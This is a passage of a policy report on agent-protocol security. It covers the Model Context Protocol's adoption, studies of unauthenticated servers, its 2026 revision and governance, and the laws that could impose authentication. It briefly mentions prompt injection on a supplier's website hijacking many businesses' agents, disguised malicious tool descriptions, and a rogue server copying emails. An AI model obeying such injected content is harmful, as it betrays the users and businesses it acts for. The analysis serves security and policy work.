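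International bodies had settled on the radio format, which lacked authentication, before the American mandate, and airlines that fly abroad would probably have used it anyway. But the mandate, along with a similar one in Europe, greatly increased the number of aircraft that depend on it. The American rule was flexible about how an aircraft found its position but strict about the radio format. The FAA (2023) later accepted equipment built to newer standards, mentioning benefits for weather forecasting, avoiding other aircraft's turbulence and tracking very fast vehicles, but did not require owners to replace what they had. If an upgrade is voluntary, receivers cannot safely reject unsigned messages, because most honest aircraft would still be sending them.

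Requiring ADS-B In receivers would make the lack of authentication matter more. Controllers can compare a suspicious broadcast with radar, and airliners have a separate collision-avoidance system that interrogates nearby transponders directly. A private pilot looking at a tablet may have neither. The new receivers would still be worth having, since the 2025 collision killed 67 people and spoofing of aircraft broadcasts has been rare. But if Congress enacts the 2031 deadline without addressing authentication, pilots in thousands more cockpits will depend on unsigned messages.

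## The Model Context Protocol: how far it has locked in and what can still change

In 2026, MCP's maintainers changed how clients and servers begin to communicate. Software that supports only the new version cannot communicate with software that supports only the old one. Developers had ten weeks to test this voluntary change, whereas aircraft owners had ten years to prepare for a compulsory change to their equipment. Although no government ordered the MCP change, developers' response to it is the best evidence so far of whether anyone can still change the protocol.

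### From Anthropic's project to a shared foundation

In March 2025, four months after MCP's release, OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, began supporting it across its own products. OpenAI was probably both joining a trend and strengthening it. Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*, counted non-trivial MCP-related software projects on GitHub. Developers started 1,163 in February 2025, 1,860 in March and 2,144 in April, so the growth had begun before OpenAI's announcement in late March. After that, a developer could write one server and reach both companies' users, which removed much of the reason to wait for a rival protocol.

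In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded with OpenAI, Google and other companies. A2A, Google's protocol for messages between agents, followed in August 2026. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the foundation's charter lets Anthropic, Block (a payments company) or OpenAI veto new projects for the first three years. A2A therefore joined with at least the tacit consent of Google's competitors. The leading protocols for tool use and agent messaging now share a sponsor, which makes a contest between them less likely. The measurements below all concern MCP, and there is much less evidence about how firmly A2A has locked in.

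### What the counts measure

| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 97 million a month | First year | Downloads of MCP's software kits |
| 400 million to almost 500 million a month | July 2026 | Downloads of MCP's software kits |
| Over 70,000 | February 2026 | Potential servers |
| About 21,000 | May 2026 | Internet addresses that a scanning company identified as MCP servers |
| 21,643 | August 2026 | Servers in the official registry |
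| 7,973 | Published May 2026 | Servers that replied correctly to a test message over the internet |
| More than 950 | July 2026 | Servers in Anthropic's directory for Claude |

The download figures are the most impressive and the hardest to interpret. Anthropic reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP development kits on 28 July 2026, four times as many as at the start of the year. The Model Context Protocol Blog (2026) reported close to half a billion the same day. These figures show that a lot of automated software production now depends on MCP, but nobody can convert them into a number of users, because a company whose systems rebuild a program every hour may download the same kit 720 times in a 30-day month.

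The server counts differ because they cover different things. Bucknall and colleagues cite a figure of 70,000, similar to the number of hosts the internet took about two decades to reach, but it counts "potential" servers, some of which may never have had a user. An internet scan cannot find servers that run on a user's own machine, and the registry lists only those whose developers submitted them. Zhou and colleagues started with 28,715 addresses that looked like MCP servers, and fewer than a third passed their test.

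The smallest count, the 950 servers in Anthropic's directory, may matter most to a regulator. Anthropic says that millions of people use these servers every day, so a rule covering them could protect far more people than one covering thousands of abandoned experiments.

Much of the installed base is also new. Chidambaram and colleagues found 33,319 substantial projects by June 2026, and almost half belonged to a second wave of growth that peaked in March. About 94% used MCP as a component of something else, such as an email or trading tool, rather than studying or securing the protocol. The developers of those projects may have little reason to follow the protocol's revisions closely.

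### How secure the running servers are

Three 2026 studies of MCP server security found serious problems, but their most striking percentages come from selected groups of servers.

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, found 640 working servers on the public internet in July and tested 414 of them. 380 of those (91.8%) did not use OAuth, a common system that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. But Padilla tested only servers that strangers could reach without logging in, which would exclude most servers that use OAuth. A server without OAuth may also restrict access another way, such as with a fixed key. Only one of the four scans measured how many servers would run tools for anyone, and it found 106 out of 464, or 23%.

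Zhou and colleagues give a better estimate for remote servers as a whole. Of the 7,973 servers they studied, about 40% required no credentials, about 29% used fixed keys, and about 30% used OAuth. This suggests that the share without OAuth is closer to 70% than to 92%.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the OAuth implementations of 119 servers. They found at least one flaw in every server, and 96.6% had a flaw in how they registered new clients. Some of the flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account on a connected service. The 96.6% applies only to servers that let unknown clients register automatically. The researchers started with 2,428 OAuth servers, kept the 1,118 that allowed this, and then dropped those they could not test. They excluded 316 because of strict company access controls, and those servers were probably among the better protected.

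Frequent changes to the authorization rules may have contributed to these flaws. The maintainers introduced OAuth in March 2025, then revised the rules in June 2025, November 2025 and July 2026. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this pace may help explain the uneven compliance. A government that revised its requirements as often could have the same problem.

In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined whether servers stay the same after a user installs them. The official registry held 8,900 servers with more than one published version, and 51.1% of them had changed their description, software packages or internet address. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed. Many of these changes were harmless rewordings. The 370 servers (4.2%) that kept their registry name but moved to a different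 internet host are more worrying. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

The registry does not record tool definitions, so a developer can change what a tool does without leaving any trace there. This is a serious gap for any rule that requires verified tool software, because an inspector could not tell from the registry whether a server's tools had changed since it was approved.

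Kraishan also scanned the code of 14,353 servers for common weaknesses. A manual check found that only 56% of the scanner's warnings were correct. After correcting for this, Kraishan estimated that about 7.6% of servers had a serious weakness, most often because their settings left them open to the internet. The scan found no openly malicious instructions in tool descriptions, but it would have missed disguised ones. Careless defaults seem to be much more common than sabotage, and they are easier for the makers of the kits to fix.

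### The revision of 28 July 2026

Suppose the weather service from the earlier example runs on three machines. Under the previous version of MCP, a client first sent an `initialize` message. The machine that received it replied with its capabilities and could issue a session number, which the client attached to every later request. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* explains that a later request failed if it reached another machine that did not recognise the number. The operator therefore had to send all of a client's requests to the same machine or give all three machines a shared record of sessions.

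The new version removes the opening exchange and the session number. Each request includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any of the three machines can handle it. This makes large services cheaper and simpler to run, but old clients still start by sending a message that the new version no longer includes.

The maintainers had set out the plan in December 2025. They froze a release candidate, a nearly final version for testing, on 21 May 2026 and published the finished specification on 28 July. They expected the teams behind the four main software kits to add support during those ten weeks, and all four did.

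The revision also makes supervision easier. Each tool call sent over the web must now name the tool in a header, a label outside the main message. A company can therefore put a gateway between its agents and outside servers that blocks or records calls to particular tools without opening every message. Servers must reject a request if the label and the contents disagree, so a client cannot get a forbidden tool past the gateway by mislabelling it. Servers may also now ask the user a question only while handling a request from that user's client, which earlier versions only recommended.

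Six changes tighten authorization, according to the Model Context Protocol Blog. The most important concerns the authorization server, which checks who a user is and issues access tokens. Clients must now check which authorization server sent a response before using it, and must not reuse one authorization server's credentials with another. This matters more for MCP than for most software because one client may connect to dozens of servers run by strangers. The new text also explains how a client can request the means to renew an expired token, which addresses part of the NSA's complaint about tokens. None of the six requires a server to ask for credentials.

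The maintainers are introducing the identity check in stages. Authorization servers should now include their name in each response, and clients must check it. In a later version, clients will be expected to reject responses that leave it out. This gives server operators time to prepare before clients start rejecting their responses. A mandate that depends on changes to both servers and clients could use the same sequence.

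The twelve-month notice period for removing features also dates from this revision. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) lists five features that developers should stop using, which can be removed from 28 July 2027 at the earliest. One is MCP's own logging feature, which the maintainers want developers to replace with general industry tools. A law that had required MCP logging by name would soon have needed an amendment.

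The maintainers removed the opening exchange without twelve months' notice. They called this a "clean break" and said they do not intend breaking changes to become normal. They expect developers who adopt the July version to be able to accept later versions without rewriting their connection code. This reassures developers, but it will make the next breaking change harder to justify, including one made for safety.

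### How fast servers and clients have moved

The Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP* concludes that the industry adopted the specification "almost immediately". It bases this on announcements by large suppliers. GitHub (2026) supported the new version before its official release and Cloudflare did so on release day, but support was still on its way to Anthropic's own Claude products that day.

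Registry-listed servers have moved much more slowly. For *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) chose 1,000 entries at random from the official registry and sent each server one old-style and one new-style message on 24 October and again on 24 November. They could compare 422 servers that had responded only to the old style in October, and 27 of these (6.4%) supported both by November.

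If 6.4% of the remaining old-only servers moved every month, half would have moved after ten and a half months and 90% after almost three years. About 59% would still support only the old version at the end of July 2027. One month of data is too little for a firm forecast. The rate could rise as deadlines approach, as it did among aircraft owners, or fall once the most attentive developers have moved their servers.

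Even at 6.4% a month, about 55% of old servers would upgrade within a year, whereas Americans replace about 6% of their cars in that time. An add-on rule that applied only to new versions of MCP software would therefore spread much faster than catalytic converters did.

The foundation's account and the measurements are compatible. The registry contains thousands of servers that hardly anyone uses, while GitHub runs a single server that many people use. If most tool calls go to a few large services, the new version's share of traffic may be much higher than its share of servers. Clients are harder to count because researchers can send messages to public servers but not to applications on other people's computers.

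Small developers also have little reason to hurry. A developer whose server runs on one machine gains almost nothing from the new design and loses nothing by waiting, as long as clients still support the old one. One development team, writing for the Agentic AI Foundation, rebuilt its client to try the new style first and return to the old opening exchange if necessary. This compatibility keeps everyone connected, but it also removes most of the pressure to upgrade. The managers of ARPANET got the last hosts to convert by cutting off the old protocol.

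The servers that upgrade last may also be the least secure. In Kraishan's scan, 44% of the 308 servers that listed an older, now-deprecated connection method had a warning for a serious weakness, compared with 12% of those that used its successor. Many of the warnings were false, but the gap is large. It probably reflects developers' neglect more than a fault in the old method.

### A registration method that clients cannot yet drop

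Client registration shows how compatibility can preserve a weak security practice. Since November 2025, the maintainers have kept Dynamic Client Registration only as a fallback. They now prefer a method in which a client's maker publishes the client's details at a web address, where the server looks them up.

The maintainers formally deprecated the old method in July 2026 and cannot remove it before July 2027. It will therefore stay in the protocol for at least 20 months after they chose a better one. The July 2026 revision even fixed a fault in the old method that had caused some authorization servers to reject desktop applications.

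There is a good reason for this patience. Of the OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues found, 46% advertised the old method. A client that stopped supporting it would lose access to every server that offered nothing else, and its users would probably blame the client. Server developers, in turn, have little reason to change while clients still accept the old method. This is lock-in, because each side depends on the other, but so far it is mild. It has lasted months, whereas the web took about two decades to make encryption normal.

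### The dispute over launching local servers

In April 2026 OX Security reported that MCP's official kits run launch commands without checking them. It called this a flaw in the protocol's design, because anyone able to change a client's settings could run any program on the user's machine. Anthropic replied that the design trusts those settings and leaves application developers to guard against tampering. This position is now part of MCP's security policy. A manifest rule proposed as a fix would have let clients launch only verified servers, which would have broken existing local servers until their developers complied.

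Anthropic's position is reasonable as a description of how the feature works. The feature is meant to start whatever program the settings name, and legitimate servers need many different commands. But the position assumes that the settings are trustworthy, which is a weaker assumption for ordinary users, who may copy settings from a website without understanding them. OX Security's case for changing the protocol is stronger for these users, because their safety otherwise depends on separate decisions by hundreds of application developers.

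The dispute is weaker evidence of lock-in than the registration method is. Anthropic argued about who was responsible and did not say that the fix would break too much software. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have accepted a fix that broke nothing. Three months later, the maintainers made a change that broke compatibility despite the size of the installed base.

The two changes also differ in whether clients can safely keep supporting the old behavior, which matters for any security rule. The July revision was easy to accommodate because a client can support both the old and new ways of starting a conversation and still get the benefits of the new one when it connects to an up-to-date server. Accepting unverified servers alongside verified ones would have defeated the purpose of the launch rule, because an attacker would use an unverified server.

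The two changes also differ in who benefits. According to Google's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless Updates*, Google helped found the working group behind the July change, which made large services cheaper to run. Manifests would have given developers more work, mainly to protect other people. Governments may be most useful for changes like manifests, since the industry already has a good reason to make changes that lower its own costs.

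### Who can change the specification

More than 2,500 people have contributed to MCP, but very few of them can make a final decision (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026, *Two Years of MCP Builders*, for the number of contributors). According to Bucknall and colleagues, ultimate authority rests with two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra, who co-created the protocol, and Den Delimarsky. Both keep their positions for life unless they choose to leave. Six core maintainers make the final decisions on technical direction. Contributors cannot remove the lead maintainers, and only the lead maintainers can propose changes to these arrangements.

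The foundation's governing board controls the budget and considers new projects, but it does not write the MCP specification. The foundation's eight platinum (top-tier) members each appoint one representative to the board. These members are Amazon's cloud division AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Members in the next tier share one seat, and the charter does not allow a ninth platinum member. All of MCP's lead and core maintainers work for these eight companies.

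Other software projects give their contributors more power than MCP does. Active contributors to Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines, elect its steering committee. In PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning project, a large majority of core maintainers can remove the lead maintainer. Bucknall and colleagues worry that MCP's leaders could favour their employers' products or decline to add a security measure that did not suit them, and that the wider community could do little about it. They do not accuse the leaders of abusing their position.

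They also acknowledge that concentrated control may be good for security. A small group can adopt an unpopular safeguard without persuading hundreds of developers, and a government that wants the safeguard only has to persuade that group. This arrangement is risky if the group refuses. Developers could copy the specification and develop it without the current leaders, but most of the companies that might support a rival already support MCP.

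The maintainers also plan a more predictable timetable of two releases a year, according to *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026). A proposed change to the standard now needs a matching automated test before it can become final. A regulator that wanted a new safeguard could plan around the release schedule and use the safeguard's test to check whether a kit had implemented it. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), published in August, already lists agent identity and security for businesses among its priorities, so part of what a mandate might require could arrive without one.

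### Kits, clients and other control points

The four main kits give their maintainers a lot of influence over new servers. Padilla blames many unprotected servers on defaults, because the standard way to create a server for the web leaves authentication off. A kit could instead turn authentication on by default, so that developers would have to deliberately switch it off. Kraishan independently recommends much the same. Such a default would resemble the free, automatic certificates that helped small websites adopt HTTPS, since the secure choice would take less work than the insecure one.

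The kits have much less influence over servers that already exist. All four kits supported the new version on 28 July. Wang and colleagues followed servers that supported only the old version, and most had not moved to the new one by late November. Someone still has to install the new kit, rebuild the server and put it online. Kits are useful for setting defaults, but they are a poor way to enforce rules because developers can also stay on an old release, modify the code or write their own.

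The makers of large clients have more power because they can block connections to servers. If Claude and ChatGPT both rejected servers that failed a check, most developers who wanted a public audience would have to comply. The client makers could start with a warning, as web browsers did with unencrypted pages. They would need to act together or under a common rule, because a company that acted alone would offer its users fewer tools than its competitors.

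A rule for these clients would miss some important users. A bank, for example, can build its own agent with the official kits and connect it to its own servers without using a consumer application. For such companies, the gateway may be the better control point. The July revision also includes an optional feature that lets an administrator decide centrally which servers employees can use. These tools help organisations that are willing to follow a rule, but they do not let a government find those that ignore it.

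Kraishan recommends recording tool definitions in the official registry and requiring users to consent again when a server moves to a different host. Clients could also remember the original host and warn users about a change without waiting for the registry. Padilla suggests that hosting companies scan for unprotected servers with dangerous tools and warn the operators before the servers go online. Hosting companies can find these operators even when the registry does not list them.

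Together these parts cover much of the public market, but none has the reach that the FAA has over controlled airspace. An unapproved server can still work with any client that accepts it.

### Protocol, version and security practice

The choice of MCP looks firmly locked in. A rival would need support from the large client makers, and those companies already fund and govern MCP. The cost of rewriting software is less of an obstacle than it used to be. GitHub suggests that developers let its coding agent update their servers and check the result against MCP's official tests, and an agent could help move a server to a different protocol in the same way. But cheaper programming gives developers no reason to move to a protocol that no client supports.

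If the client makers agreed on a successor, they could introduce it much as they introduced the July revision, with clients supporting both protocols for several years. The lock-in therefore depends more on agreement among a few companies than on the protocol's messages. A government that tried to impose a rival without those companies would face the difficulties that made OSI fail. With their help it might succeed, but it would have little need for a rival, because the same companies could amend MCP.

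The version of MCP in use is much less locked in. The maintainers changed a basic part of the protocol within eight months of announcing the plan, and the main software development kits were ready on time. The delay comes afterwards, because thousands of developers have no pressing reason to update. A mandate could shorten this delay by setting a date for the large clients to stop accepting old versions, but users would then lose some useful servers that their developers no longer maintain.

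How easily MCP's security practices can still change depends on the safeguard. The developer of a server that asks for no credentials could start requiring them tomorrow without waiting for anyone else, because the main clients already support OAuth. The gap is therefore due to neglect or a poor default, and MCP's growth has not made it much harder to fix on any one server. Replacing the registration method or accepting only verified software requires clients and servers to change together, so each new server that relies on the old arrangement adds to what a later rule would break.

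## Which laws and public bodies could impose the requirements, and when

Developers who leave their MCP servers unprotected mostly lack a reason to change, and a law could give them one. None of the laws below names MCP, and nearly all of them regulate companies or products rather than the specification. They could still lead developers to add authentication, because the specification already supports it.

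### Laws that protect the data

A US hospital that connects an agent to its patient records through an MCP server that requires no credentials is already breaking the law. Since 2005, the security rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, has required hospitals, insurers and their contractors to control access to electronic records, verify who is requesting access and record activity. The rule applies whichever protocol carries the data.

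Since May 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required organisations to protect almost all personal data with security measures appropriate to the risk. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue companies for careless security under its general power over unfair business practices.

Lock-in barely affects laws like these because they don't depend on a particular technology. But they are vague, so a developer can't easily tell whether a fixed key is "appropriate". Regulators also usually learn about a weak server only after someone has misused it.

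### NIST's standards initiative

NIST, which writes most of the US government's technical guidance, cannot fine anyone. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists its aims as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. It describes the problem as a "fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption", so the initiative is meant at least as much to get people to use agents as to make agents safe.

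NIST's output so far is preparatory. In the spring it asked for comments on agent security and on identity, and planned listening sessions about obstacles to adoption in particular industries. It published a post on agent identity in August, and Booth et al.'s *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed in October. NIST plans more posts and a resource hub, according to Captain Compliance's *NIST’s Warning on Agentic AI*. On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on agent systems, which is meant to give later standards a common vocabulary. Comments on the draft are open until 18 December.

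Booth and colleagues limit the identity project to agents inside organisations, where the organisation has more control over both the agents and the systems they use. They leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. The project would produce a practice guide showing how to build an example system from commercial products. Starting inside organisations is sensible because a company that controls both sides can adopt a new identity system by itself, as organisations did with SSH. But the project does not yet help the restaurant whose agent buys from a supplier's agent it has never dealt with.

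Meta Intelligence reports that NIST also plans an "AI Agent Interoperability Profile" for the last quarter of 2026, with MCP and A2A as its baselines. NIST did not mention the profile in its launch announcement, and there was no sign of a published version in early December, so the date is too uncertain for companies to plan around.

A regulator also can't yet cite a finished standard for tracing what an agent does on someone's behalf. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes the November meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), where two working groups discussed agent identity. Delegation and traceability had a "birds of a feather" session, which the IETF holds to find out whether a subject should have a working group.

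### How voluntary guidance becomes binding

National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) predicts that NIST's voluntary work on agents will turn into obligations by 2027. It cites as precedent NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published as voluntary guidance in January 2023. Within 18 months, the framework had appeared in executive orders, state laws and government purchasing.

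Government purchasing is the most direct way to impose the requirements. In June 2015 NIST published security guidance, SP 800-171, for contractors that hold sensitive government information. The Defense Department then required its contractors to follow it by the end of 2017, about 30 months later. For years the department mostly relied on contractors to assess themselves, and it began phasing certification requirements into contracts only in November 2025, about eight years after the deadline. A similar rule for agents could be binding by 2027, but if systematic checking were as slow to follow, open servers could still be running in 2030.

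Purchasing rules bind only government suppliers, but one requiring authenticated MCP servers would be more likely to succeed than GOSIP was, because suppliers could meet it with the protocol their other customers already use. The *National Law Review* article reports that private buyers have started asking for MCP compliance in their tenders.

States can also reward companies for following guidance. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, can protect a company that substantially follows a NIST framework and finds a violation through an internal review.

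Courts can apply negligence law without new legislation. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio to receive the weather warnings, and most tug owners did not supply one. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. He later expressed the test as a formula, under which someone is negligent if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, times the loss, *L*. If authentication costs a company $2,000 a year and prevents a 1% annual chance of a $1 million leak, *PL* is $10,000, so the company should have paid for it. NIST guidance would help a victim show that the precaution was well known and practical.

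Negligence law has limits as a safety policy. It applies only after the harm, and the victim has to trace the leak to a particular server, though many MCP servers keep no useful logs. A hobbyist who published the server may also have no money to pay damages. However, since January 2026, a company that developed or used an AI system cannot defend itself in California by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

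Courts can occasionally hold the people who write standards liable. In 1996 New Jersey's highest court held the American Association of Blood Banks liable to a man who had contracted HIV from a transfusion, because the association had not recommended an available screening test. Other courts have refused to hold standards bodies responsible. MCP's maintainers also have a stronger defense than the association did, because their specification recommends most of the relevant precautions.

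In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that its agent failed to identify itself properly on Amazon's site. If Amazon wins, large websites will find it easier to require agents to identify themselves, with each site setting its own terms.

President Trump created the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws, so it is more likely to remove obligations than to add them. The *National Law Review* article also predicts that the task force will use NIST standards when it decides what counts as reasonable care, which looks mistaken.

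### An accord in place of a statute

The FCC relied on a 1962 law to require digital tuners in television sets. No American agency has an equivalent law for agent software. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would let people sue over defective AI systems under federal law, but Congress has not passed it.

The administration has chosen to cooperate with AI companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the White House released an executive order and an accord with the companies on 29 September 2026, and that the vice-president praised working with them rather than regulating them. Six leading developers took part. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) adds that the Director of National Intelligence may let the industry set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security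 standards.

For agent protocols, such a body could achieve more than NIST can. Its members could all start rejecting unprotected servers on the same day, so no client maker would be at a disadvantage for going first, and nobody would have to write to thousands of server developers.

Members of a private standards body might write rules to suit themselves. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire-safety association to vote down approval of plastic conduit, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that they had no immunity from antitrust law. A group of client makers that shut out outside servers, citing security, could face the same accusation, perhaps rightly. A private body's rules would also bind only its members unless a law or contract extended them.

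### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets general security rules for software and hardware that companies supply commercially in the EU and that can connect to a device or network. Manufacturers will have to ship secure default settings, prevent unauthorised access, record relevant activity and fix vulnerabilities, normally for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

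Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to alert the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in their product. The main duties start on 11 December 2027.

How much of this applies to MCP depends on the part.

- **The specification** is a document, so the Act does not cover it.
- **The official software kits** are free and open source. The foundation behind them is probably an "open-source software steward", an organisation that gives lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use. Stewards need a cybersecurity policy, must cooperate with the authorities and must report exploited vulnerabilities in software they help develop. They cannot be fined for breaking these rules.
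- **Client applications** that users install are products, and their makers are responsible for the open-source parts inside them. A company that ships an MCP kit in its application must check that the kit is safe enough to include, and must tell the kit's maintainers about any flaw it finds.
- **Servers** fall on both sides of the line. One that a company sells for customers to run themselves is a product. One that runs on the internet is normally a service, and the Act covers it only if it is the remote part of a product from the same manufacturer.

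Under the last distinction, the weather server, which anyone's client can call, would probably be outside the Act, and so would a hobbyist's free server. The unprotected servers that Zhou and colleagues found were on the internet, so the Act and its multimillion-euro fines may not apply to most of them. The Act could still affect them indirectly if client makers decided that connecting to unprotected servers made their own products unsafe.

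There is good reason to treat stewards more lightly. A foundation that risked a €15 million fine for publishing free code might stop publishing it, and the companies that profit from the code are better able to pay for security. But a safe default in four kits would protect more people than separate fixes in thousands of products, and the Act puts the least pressure on the people who choose those defaults.

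The main duties do not apply to products on the market before 11 December 2027 unless the manufacturer later modifies them substantially. The reporting duty applies to these products even if they are not modified.

The European Commission could target agent clients more specifically without a new law by adding them to the Act's list of "important" products. Makers of listed products, such as browsers and password managers, must follow recognised standards or, in many cases, submit to an outside assessment. Neither agent clients nor agent servers are on the list. The Commission must generally give at least 12 months' notice when it adds a category, so it could bring in agent clients within a couple of years.

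The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, lets people claim compensation for damage from defective software without proving negligence. It covers injuries, damaged property and destroyed personal data. It does not cover a data leak by itself, so a patient whose records became public would still need to rely on the GDPR.

### The AI Act and the Digital Markets Act

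The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use. A company whose agent screens job applicants or assesses credit must keep logs, allow human oversight and protect the system against attack. These "high-risk" duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but a 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. They were postponed partly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready.

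None of these duties would apply to an agent that books restaurant tables through the same MCP servers. The Act also requires component suppliers to give makers of high-risk systems the information and access they need, but it exempts free and open-source tools. MCP's software development kits are exempt, so the maker of the recruitment agent is left to work out whether the agent's connections are secure.

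The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is about competition and binds the very large platforms that the Commission designates as "gatekeepers". In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must give rival AI services access to the Android features that its own Gemini assistant uses. This shows that the Commission can dictate technical connections in some detail, though only to a few companies and only to give rivals access. The DMA lets a gatekeeper protect the security of its system if the measures are necessary and proportionate. A requirement to authenticate every outside agent would probably pass that test, but one that exempted the gatekeeper's own agents would be much harder to defend.

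Virtual assistants are among the services that can make a company a gatekeeper. If the Commission designated a large assistant, it could influence which tools the assistant connects to, but it would need another law to require those tools to be safe.

### China and the ITU

China has both recommended and mandatory national standards, with mandatory ones reserved for matters such as health, safety and national security. Its standards bodies have been drafting recommended standards on how agents identify themselves and connect. A recommended standard isn't binding by itself, but the government can introduce mandatory standards quickly. In March 2025 it published one for labelling AI-generated content, and companies had to comply by 1 September, less than six months later.

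A Chinese mandate for agents could arrive just as quickly, and foreign companies would have to comply to operate there. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) acknowledges that China's approach allows decisive regulation but considers it incompatible with cross-border frameworks. If Chinese rules required a different way of identifying agents, developers might have to support two systems, or the network might split.

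The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, also works on AI standards. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) notes that ISO, IEEE, the World Wide Web Consortium and several others do too, but finds less duplication among them than one might expect. ITU recommendations are voluntary until a country writes them into its own law. They could matter where telecoms regulators routinely do this, but are unlikely to set the pace for a protocol that American companies maintain.

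### The legal dates beside MCP's releases

Anthropic released MCP on 25 November 2024, and the maintainers published the Agentic AI Foundation's latest version of the protocol on 28 July 2026. The gaps below are in whole months.

| Date | What applies | Gap from MCP's release | Gap from the July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2018 | GDPR's security duty | 78 before | 98 before |
| 17 February 2026 | NIST's initiative (no legal duty) | 15 after | 5 before |
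| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | 22 after | 1 after |
| 9 December 2026 | Product Liability Directive | 24 after | 4 after |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act, high-risk uses | 36 after | 16 after |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | 37 after | 16 after |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act, high-risk AI inside products | 44 after | 24 after |

Most of the 37-month gap is lead time that the EU gave industry, not a slow reaction to MCP. The EU published the Cyber Resilience Act on 20 November 2024, five days before MCP came out. The Act could still cover MCP because it regulates connected software in general.

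A new law would take longer. The Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in September 2022, and its main duties will apply 63 months later. If a government decided in December 2026 to write a law about agent protocols and moved at that speed, the law would take effect in early 2032.

At two releases a year, MCP's maintainers will publish two or three more versions before the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act begin in December 2027. They can remove the features they deprecated in July 2026 starting on 28 July 2027, about four months before those duties begin. Companies that sell in Europe could reasonably use December 2027 as their own deadline for dropping weak methods. But if old servers keep upgrading at the 6.4% a month that Wang and colleagues measured, about 44% of those that had not upgraded by late November 2026 will still support only the old version when the duties begin.

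### Whether governments should act

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and others, warns that insecure infrastructure could become hard to reverse once many people depend on it. This is the main argument for acting early. The best reply is that it depends on the safeguard: for MCP, the warning applies much better to changes that clients and servers have to make together than to adding authentication to a single server.

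In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, a piece for GovAI, Chan argues that companies will build most of what agents need. Customers want agents they can control, so developers have good reason to offer limited permissions, previews of an agent's actions and ways to undo them. Websites want to keep out malicious bots and let useful agents in. But customers are much less likely to choose an agent for its effect on everyone else. Chan gives the example of several businesses that manage their stock with the same company's agent. One prompt injection on a supplier's website could hijack the agents at all of these businesses.

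Chan therefore sees a stronger case for governments to manage such shared risks, for instance through "circuit breakers" that restrict agents in an emergency. US regulators standardised circuit breakers for stock trading only after the crash of 1987. Even for these risks, Chan recommends monitoring before any major intervention. If monitoring shows that private systems are failing, governments could bring companies together, regulate them or build the missing systems themselves. He thinks only one job clearly requires government, which is letting agents' software check official IDs.

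Chan expects companies to take security seriously partly because Google and Microsoft have reputations to lose. That applies to the big clients, but much less to an unknown developer with a server in the registry. Chan also rightly cites HTTPS as a private success, but that success came slowly. Still, the many open MCP servers do not prove that the market has failed, since most of them may be tests.

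The weakest part of Chan's advice is the timing. If governments start legislating only after monitoring reveals serious failures, protection may arrive five years later. They could shorten that delay by preparing legal powers while they monitor, without committing anyone to a particular rule. Chan also warns that governments may lack the technical skill to do this well, and that lobbying could make the results worse. Those are good reasons to keep any early rule simple.

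In *Open Protocols Can Prevent AI Monopolies* (2025), Isobel Moure, Tim O'Reilly and Ilan Strauss, from a project at the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), worry instead that AI companies could trap users by controlling the data their assistants accumulate. They argue that open protocols help only if those companies give others access. They would want governments to protect openness above all.

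Their critics can answer that open access also lets in attackers, as it did with the unofficial Postmark server that copied users' emails. Security rules and open access are compatible if the criteria are public and also bind the client makers' own tools. Otherwise, a safety rule could become the means of exclusion that the SSRC paper warns about.

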